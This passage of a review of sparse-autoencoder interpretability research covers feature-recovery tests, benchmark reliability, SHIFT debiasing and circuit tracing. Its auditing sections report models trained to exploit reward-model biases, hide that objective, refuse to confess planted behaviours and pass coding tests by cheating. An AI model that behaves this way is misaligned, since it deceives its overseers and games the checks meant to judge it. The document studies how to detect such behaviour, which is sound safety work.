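The negative results from the harmful-intent test, the probing study and the unlearning study came from overlapping groups of people, so they shouldn't count as three independent findings. Neel Nanda was the main senior author on the probing paper, and his DeepMind colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan advised on it. Arthur Conmy, also at DeepMind, co-wrote the unlearning paper with two others. All three DeepMind researchers also signed the company's March 2025 post. The probing and unlearning papers both came out of MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety.

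This overlap doesn't obviously bias the results against SAEs, since DeepMind's team had invested heavily in them. Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, who led the probing study, were at MIT and began with the hypothesis that SAEs would help. The greater risk is that researchers who talk to one another will choose similar tests and make similar assumptions.

A separate group, mostly at Stanford, wrote AxBench, although they thanked Nanda. They had a competing method, ReFT-r1, but this can't explain why prompting and the difference of means also beat SAEs. The replies by Arad and colleagues and by Jørgensen and Hansen came from universities in Israel, the United States and Denmark. Both groups improved the SAE scores substantially, but neither matched prompting.

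The studies also overlapped in the models and SAEs they tested. Wu, Kantamneni and their colleagues relied mainly on Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, as did both replies, and Farrell and colleagues used them for their main comparison. A flaw in those SAEs could have affected all of the results. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk somewhat by repeating their work on Llama, and Wang and colleagues reduced it further by training their own SAEs. Before any selection, these scored between 0.13 and 0.17 for steering, about as low as Gemma Scope had in AxBench.

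## Tests of whether the latents are real features

An SAE can perform worse than a probe just because the task suits probes. Some researchers therefore tested more directly whether latents match a model's features, rather than relying on practical tasks. They had no list of true features to check against, so they used artificial data, compared SAEs with one another, and compared trained SAEs with partly random ones.

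### Artificial data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them, at varying strengths, to make each activation. They then trained four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK), each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the number of features and how many were typically active.

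For each feature, Korznikov and colleagues took the latent with the closest decoder direction and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features. They think TopK's strict limit on active latents left it less room for alternative solutions.

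In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot by learning those and approximating the rest. The most common 43% account for nearly 99% of the activity, so TopK's 43% is also better than it sounds. But listing every feature in a model requires finding the rare ones too.

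The features in this test were independent of one another, unlike those of real language. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), in which features are correlated and some are active only when a broader feature is. TopK again came closest to the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard such data as a minimum test, because a design that fails when activations really are sums of features is unlikely to work on a language model.

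### Composition, absorption and splitting

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly even if none of its latents matches a true feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. Suppose a model stores these as six directions at right angles, and every input is one coloured shape. A dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations can represent a blue square with one latent, whereas a dictionary of the six true features needs two.

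Both reconstructions are exact, but the second dictionary is sparser, so training favours it. If colour and shape are equally strong, its "blue square" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". By the 0.8 standard, the dictionary has recovered none of the six features.

A single latent may combine several simpler features, a fault called composition. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, to see whether they were sums of simpler directions. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

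Feature absorption, the fault behind the "elephant" example, has a similar cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope latent that responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. When they asked the model for the first letter of "short", its answer depended on the "short" latent. This effect mostly disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction. For this word, the "short" latent had replaced the S latent as the source of first-letter information.

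The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are perpendicular directions, each active at strength 1. Two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation just as well at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature was active only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

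Feature splitting is often less harmful. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". The two latents together still identify the letter. But larger dictionaries tend to split concepts further, and the training loss doesn't show how much splitting is right.

Leask and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size by moving latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others mostly repeated what it already had, in more specific forms. Larger dictionaries also contain more latents that combine or subdivide simpler concepts.

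### What Matryoshka SAEs repaired

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce absorption by changing the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct each activation on their own. The first 6,144 had to do the same, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

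Σₘ ||x − x̂ₘ||²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without its special latent, so the S latent has a reason to stay active.

On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. They also needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK SAEs needed three. However, they explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

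Bussmann and colleagues concluded that such faults come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental to SAEs. That seems right for absorption, but fixing absorption did not make Matryoshka SAEs better at finding true features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. Their first test had no broad and narrow features, so absorption was not the problem there. SynthSAEBench has such features, but Matryoshka latents were still slightly further from the true features than BatchTopK latents were.

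### Different dictionaries from different seeds

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If SAEs found a model's one true set of features, the seed should hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

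Two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even though TopK did best on the artificial data.

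Two SAEs can learn completely different dictionaries and still reconstruct the same activations equally well. For example, if activations are spread evenly around a circle, one SAE might learn three directions 120 degrees apart, and another the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. The closest latents would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of them would match.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of something like this in 96 SAEs for GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, although this study used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable latents mostly responded to spelling fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them damaged reconstruction and prediction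 much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents did not reappear individually, but they lay in a region of the activation space that did. The low overlap between seeds therefore makes the important latents look more arbitrary than they are, at least in GPT-2.

### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They kept part of each SAE random and trained the rest, in three ways:

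- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay random, but the encoder learns when to activate each latent.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, but the SAE learns the decoder directions and the thresholds.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

If the usual measures can show that an SAE has learned real features, a fully trained SAE should score far higher than these. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma.

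| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 on the probing test. The editing test copies latents from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. Automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

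Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. They took the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did as well on all of them. Across models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training clearly improves SAEs, but it raises scores on these measures so little that a high score is weak evidence of real features.

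The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to a feature. Probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the decoder's freedom to move explains only part of the result.

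The editing score is also flawed because it averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. One frozen decoder for Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

Random latents can do well at probing partly because there are so many of them. Among 73,728 latents, a few are likely to track any given concept by chance, and the test uses the best one. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that researchers face the same problem when they search thousands of latents for a correlation and treat the best match as a discovery.

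Trained latents sometimes clearly beat random directions. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies SAEs to predictions about clinical trials, latents detected a set of attributes with a mean F1 of 0.399, compared with 0.221 for random directions and 0.137 for neurons. But in predicting whether a trial would be completed, the SAE probe was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the random one, a difference that could be due to chance.

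Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues did this by shuffling their model's weights, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports results for Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, SAEs for untrained and trained models had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores, presumably because an untrained model's activations still reflect patterns in the text.

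### SAEBench and its reliability

Researchers usually compare SAE designs with SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes the probing and editing tests above. In May 2026, David Chanin, who co-led the absorption study, checked six SAEBench measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He reran them on the same SAE with different seeds, tracked the scores during training, and used SynthSAEBench to see whether better dictionaries scored higher.

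Two measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), based on Marks and colleagues' gender experiment, measures how much bias disappears when the relevant latents are deleted. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms only the classifier for that class. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. With the standard 10 deleted, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP scores had almost no correlation with how close a dictionary was to the true features. Bussmann and colleagues had cited large gains on both measures as evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. Those gains are now weak evidence, but the lower absorption rate of Matryoshka SAEs doesn't depend on them.

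The other measures were better but noisy. Chanin calculated that two single runs of SAEBench's original probing test with one latent must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder differed by about 0.03, although they averaged three runs, which reduces the noise. The most reliable test was a newer version that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

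Even that test was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, the best variant was different for each seed. Small improvements that researchers published after one run per design may therefore have been noise.

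Chanin could not check interpretability scores or the editing test against known features, because both need real language. He also points out that a measure could pass all his checks and still be misleading on a real model.

### What would count as a true feature

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't break down into simpler parts). SAEs fail to meet all three conditions, but that doesn't prove that models have no canonical features, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether they do. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one training algorithm recovers all the true features if activations follow a particular statistical model. Recovering them all is therefore possible in principle, but the proof applies to a language model only if its activations meet those assumptions.

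A less demanding standard is that the model must use the feature, which steering can show. This standard can't single out one correct dictionary, because amplifying a "blue square" latent would affect the output in much the same way as amplifying "blue" and "square" together. The "short" latent also affects the model's answers about first letters, though its name doesn't suggest this.

A latent can be useful without meeting either standard. The question-mark latent revealed a flaw in DeepMind's harmful-intent data that anyone could confirm by reading the prompts, regardless of how Gemma represents question marks. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

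This is not enough when a conclusion depends on a latent staying inactive. If a latent for deception is inactive, the model may be honest, or it may be deceiving in a way that a more specific latent has absorbed, as the "short" latent absorbed "starts with S".

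## The hidden-objective audit and the use of sparse autoencoders for discovery

An auditor can use an incomplete dictionary to look for a problem, though not to rule one out. An active latent is only a lead, which the auditor can check by other means. The best-known test of SAEs in this role is an auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025.

### A model trained to hide its objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models. A reward model rates a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human judges, and may reward things that people don't want. The trained model gave answers that reward models supposedly score highly, even where users would not like them.

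The training began with synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives as examples a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belongs there, and a preference for camelCase Python variable names, although snake_case is standard. The researchers then trained the model on chats that exploited 47 of the biases. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a research newsletter, the model also began to exploit the other five, which had appeared only in the documents. This suggests it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

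Finally, the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective. Hiding the objective was also a way of pursuing it, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training may have affected a chatbot's behaviour.

### The four teams

Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could use it only through an API.

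Two of the three teams with full access could use SAEs. Both quickly found latents related to reward-model biases and worked out the objective from there. The third team, which could not use SAEs, began the model's answer with what looked like private notes about things not to mention and let the model continue. The continuation revealed the objective. The team with only API access did not find the objective.

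The game showed that outsiders with enough access could uncover a hidden objective. It is much weaker evidence for SAEs, since a team without them also won. The teams had different members, and every team with SAEs also had the training data, so the results can't separate the value of the SAEs from that of the data.

Once everyone knew the hidden objective, the researchers compared eight techniques for finding it. Analysing the training data and examining SAE latents worked best, although keyword searches of the data required knowing what to look for. Another technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model had learned to hide the objective only in the role of the assistant, and Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". This happened in only 1.2% of samples. Having the model complete a third-person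 description of the assistant worked in 11.4%.

### Semantic search and later versions of the game

The SAE result looks less impressive beside semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording. Marks acknowledged soon afterwards that semantic search had been a good baseline in the game. He took this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability in general is less necessary than he had thought, because training data had proved easier than expected to understand without it.

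In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind noted that some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", because a small fraction of the auditing teams' data consisted of the obviously suspicious synthetic documents. Nanda's team still thought the game was great work, but found it highly unclear whether such solutions would work on a real hidden goal. A model that acquired a bad aim during ordinary training might have no documents in its data that spelled it out.

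*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the SAEs had another advantage. Anthropic had trained them on the synthetic documents, so they had the opportunity to learn latents for the planted biases. In the replication, the researchers planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and used a standard SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They summed each latent's values at the token that marks the assistant's turn, across many prompts, and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals.

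One of these latents was active on the synthetic documents and where the model exploited a bias, such as by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging the user to vote. In the original Llama, however, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and only partly to machine learning, so its usual meaning would have misled anyone who looked it up. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective, and they were unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that did not. Still, the SAE supplied a possible lead, while the two role-playing techniques that had worked on Claude revealed almost nothing about this model.

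Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore had AI agents play it repeatedly. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. Running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not be representative.

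### SHIFT

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, published a year before the auditing game, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to repair a classifier. This was the gender experiment that Marks later offered as a fairer kind of test than DeepMind's sparse probes. The task came from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

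The method, called SHIFT, starts by finding the latents on which the classifier depends. For a latent with value f, the effect of switching it off on the classifier's loss m is approximately

effect ≈ −f × ∂m/∂f

The slope ∂m/∂f may change as f falls, so Marks and colleagues averaged it over ten points between f and zero. This method left 67 latents in Pythia-70M. They read the text that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, and switched those off. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

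| Accuracy on balanced data (%) | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier is least accurate on. In concept bottleneck probing, the main competing method, the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches each concept on a list.

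SHIFT nearly equalled a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labels that separated gender from profession. The method as designed depended on the SAE. The researchers tried the same method with neurons but gave up when almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for detecting gender, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

### Deleting gendered words

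The task turned out to be easier than it looked. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post from no later than March 2025, reports that much of the improvement came from switching off ten latents at the very start of the model, where activations represent little more than individual words. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

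The post's baseline was a new probe trained on the biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mr" removed. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On a different model, a probe on the word embeddings alone reached 92.7%, so the task barely needs a language model.

The comparison is a little less one-sided than it looks from these figures. The 93.7% came from a probe in layer 1. In layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, deleting words gave only 86.5%, well below SHIFT with retraining. Someone with only the biased data would have no obvious way to tell which layer was better. Deleting words also requires knowing about the gender problem in advance, whereas SHIFT might reveal it.

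One commenter on the post said that such an experiment can test two separate things, whether a method works as intended and whether it beats a simple alternative. SHIFT had worked as intended, since switching off the latents removed the classifier's dependence on gender, but it had not beaten a simple alternative. Perhaps it had worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deleting words fails.

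Marks's view that the conceptual case survived depends on removing a known spurious correlation without labelled data that isolates it, not on discovering one. He was not even sure that interpretability helps with discovery, but he knew of no other technique except concept bottlenecks that could do the removal without such data. Deleting words also needed no such data here, but only because a short list of words captures most of what a biography reveals about gender. No such list exists for his other example, a model that tells people what they already believe.

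That argument gives a reason to try SHIFT on harder problems, but success on Bias in Bios is weak evidence of how well it would work on them. The post suggested using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception or to make a reward model less sycophantic. Researchers have nevertheless kept using Bias in Bios. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests a newer method on it, and the baselines include SHIFT but not word deletion.

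### Known and unknown concepts

By mid-2025 SAEs had lost most comparisons on detection and steering, but researchers kept reporting discoveries made with them. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reconcile these results by distinguishing concepts that are inputs to a task from concepts that are its outputs. The probing study, AxBench and the unlearning experiments all began with a known concept, while the successful studies used SAEs to find one.

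Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about collections of text, which Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues had published earlier that year. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the latents that best predict some outcome, and has a language model describe them. Given news headlines and the number of readers each attracted, it produces hypotheses such as "headlines about protests attract more readers". Latents from speeches in the US Congress included one for criticism of Congress's failure to act and a less promising one for people named Katie or Kathryn.

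Another study used an SAE to find differences between two versions of the language model OLMo 2. The larger version was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference few people would have thought to test for. Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on how Claude plans a rhyme. Researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word.

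Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by considering what happens when a latent is unreliable. Suppose a latent for protests is active on only half of the headlines about protests. The latent is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the hypothesis that protests attract readers, which the researcher can then test by labelling the headlines directly. If the hypothesis is wrong, the researcher has lost only the time spent testing it.

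Checking can catch false leads, but it cannot reveal a concept that the dictionary lacks. A missed hypothesis is a lost opportunity in a study of headlines, but it can be more serious in a model audit because it may be the one the auditor needed to find.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts also doesn't fit every case. In SHIFT, the researchers act on a concept they may already know, and Marks's argument for it rests on a shortage of labelled examples. A linear probe is a strong competitor when it has labelled examples to learn from, so having them may matter more than whether the concept is known. SAEs don't automatically win when the concept is unknown either, since finding the hidden objective was a discovery task and semantic search did well at it.

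### Latents for known and unknown entities

After its change of direction, Google DeepMind continued to cite a discovery about hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for Gemma Scope latents that were active on one group but not the other.

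They scored each unknown-entity latent as the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known entities on which it was active. A latent active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known players would score 0.85 for players. They took each latent's lowest score across the four entity types, so a latent that worked only for films would score low, and they excluded latents that were often active on random text.

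The latents that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. One known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while an unknown-entity latent was active on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity latents were active on these more often and the known-entity latents less often.

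Steering showed that the latents affected the model's behavior. When the researchers amplified the unknown-entity latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it declined to answer nearly every question, even about a famous player. When they amplified the known-entity latent, the model invented details about a nonexistent player instead of saying it didn't know, as it normally would. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so chat training had apparently reused an existing mechanism.

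Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of that mechanism. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. When Gemma recalls a fact about an entity, certain heads copy that fact from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. The unknown-entity direction makes these heads attend less to the name.

It is less clear that this required an SAE. The researchers had already sorted the entities into known and unknown, and could have computed a difference of means from the same labels. Google DeepMind noted that many methods can find a direction that interferes with a model saying "I don't know". It found this one interesting because the search had not used refusals, so the effect on them was a real finding about the model. That is a good reason to believe the finding, but a difference of means would not have used refusals either.

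### Comparisons with other ways of generating hypotheses

In the same discussion with Marks, the DeepMind researcher who had likened SAEs to clustering wrote that it was still unclear whether SAEs generate hypotheses better than other techniques. Many of those techniques don't require access to a model's activations or expensive training beforehand.

SAEs have a measured advantage in analysing collections of text. Movva and colleagues compared their SAE method with prompting a language model for hypotheses, counting short phrases, and topic modelling, which is close to clustering and groups texts by the words they share. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses and that human raters found them more helpful. The two papers have the same five authors, so this is not an independent assessment, and the result concerns patterns in text rather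 than the behaviour of a model.

The evidence on models is less favourable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

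The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts and collect the responses, which is close to automated transcript reading. Three versions of this method had success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with SAEs, because it could use latents for AI governance and criticism of government to choose its questions. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two prompt-writing tools, and 14 times with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

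In another case, the agent failed even though the latents were relevant. The model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Latents for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore distinguish between a tool that reveals evidence and an agent that can use it. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and they expected that better agents might narrow the gap. The failure is partly due to the agent, although the same agent managed to use the prompt-writing tools.

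Models that had learned from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned from conversations. The 2025 game also relied on documents, so it may have made SAEs and other tools look better than they would on models that are harder to audit. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which uses SAEs among other tools on medical models with planted biases, also found that what the tools reveal depends on the model. One of the other tools revealed less about gender-biased models that had kept more of their original chat quality.

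Researchers planted all of these behaviours through narrow training, which tends to leave a small, readable trace in a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with those that arise naturally. Natural behaviours are harder to test on because nobody knows in advance which ones a model has, so an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the tool failed or there was nothing to find.

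## Anthropic's work from circuit tracing to its change of priorities in December 2026

In March 2025, the same month Google DeepMind's team announced that it was deprioritising SAE research, Anthropic published a method built on a relative of the SAE. An SAE shows which latents are active at one point in a model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) aimed to trace how latents in early layers activate latents in later ones and eventually determine the next token.

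In an essay that spring, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent advances in interpretability had opened up the "tantalizing possibility" that people might understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Computations are hard to trace with SAEs because an MLP lies between the latents of one layer and those of the next. The MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one latent depends on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output as a sparse sum of directions, so each active latent adds a fixed direction to the output, in proportion to the latent's value.

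In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream in one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This makes the resulting diagrams much simpler, because a concept that several layers build up together can be one latent instead of a chain of similar ones. In symbols, for layer ℓ:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ) a_1 + D(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

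Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, E_ℓ holds the encoder directions and a_ℓ holds the latents' values. D(k→ℓ) holds the directions that layer k's latents write to layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as a latent's value grows, so it should shrink values less than an L1 penalty does. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

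The researchers then replaced the output of every MLP in the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder's predictions. The altered model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers kept only those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, but the gap was still large. Errors can build up across layers because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

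### Attribution graphs

A replacement that agrees with the model half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. For each prompt they studied, Ameisen and colleagues therefore added back whatever the transcoder had missed in each layer. They also froze a rescaling step and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original model. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

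With those parts frozen, latents affect one another linearly, and researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the possible next tokens. The strength of a connection is the earlier latent's value multiplied by the weight linking it to the later one. For example, a latent with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8, and one with a value of 1 and a weight of −0.3 contributes −0.3. With only these two connections, the later latent receives 0.5 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

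In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and correctly wrote "DAG". In the graph's three main paths, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to latents for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to latents for writing "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it matters mainly by changing the attention patterns. Their method freezes these patterns and does not explain them, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

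The full graphs are also too big to read. About a hundred latents are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour explained. This often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known finding came from a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jack Lindsey led. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models write one token at a time, so the model might have started the second line without an ending in mind and looked for a rhyme only at the last word.

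In the graph, latents for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The latents therefore influenced the ending, and the model adapted the rest of the line to suit it.

Dictionary learning succeeded here as a tool of discovery, and Google DeepMind has cited this as a success. It was one of the better cases; Lindsey and colleagues estimated in the companion paper that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

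### Can the graphs be trusted?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing a latent's strength in the original model and checking whether other latents and the output changed as the graph predicted. The effects generally went in the predicted direction, with some deviations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on a mechanism other researchers had already worked out, which GPT-2 uses to judge whether one number is greater than another. Goodfire considered the replication a success, but saw hints that transcoders might break a computation down differently from the way the model does.

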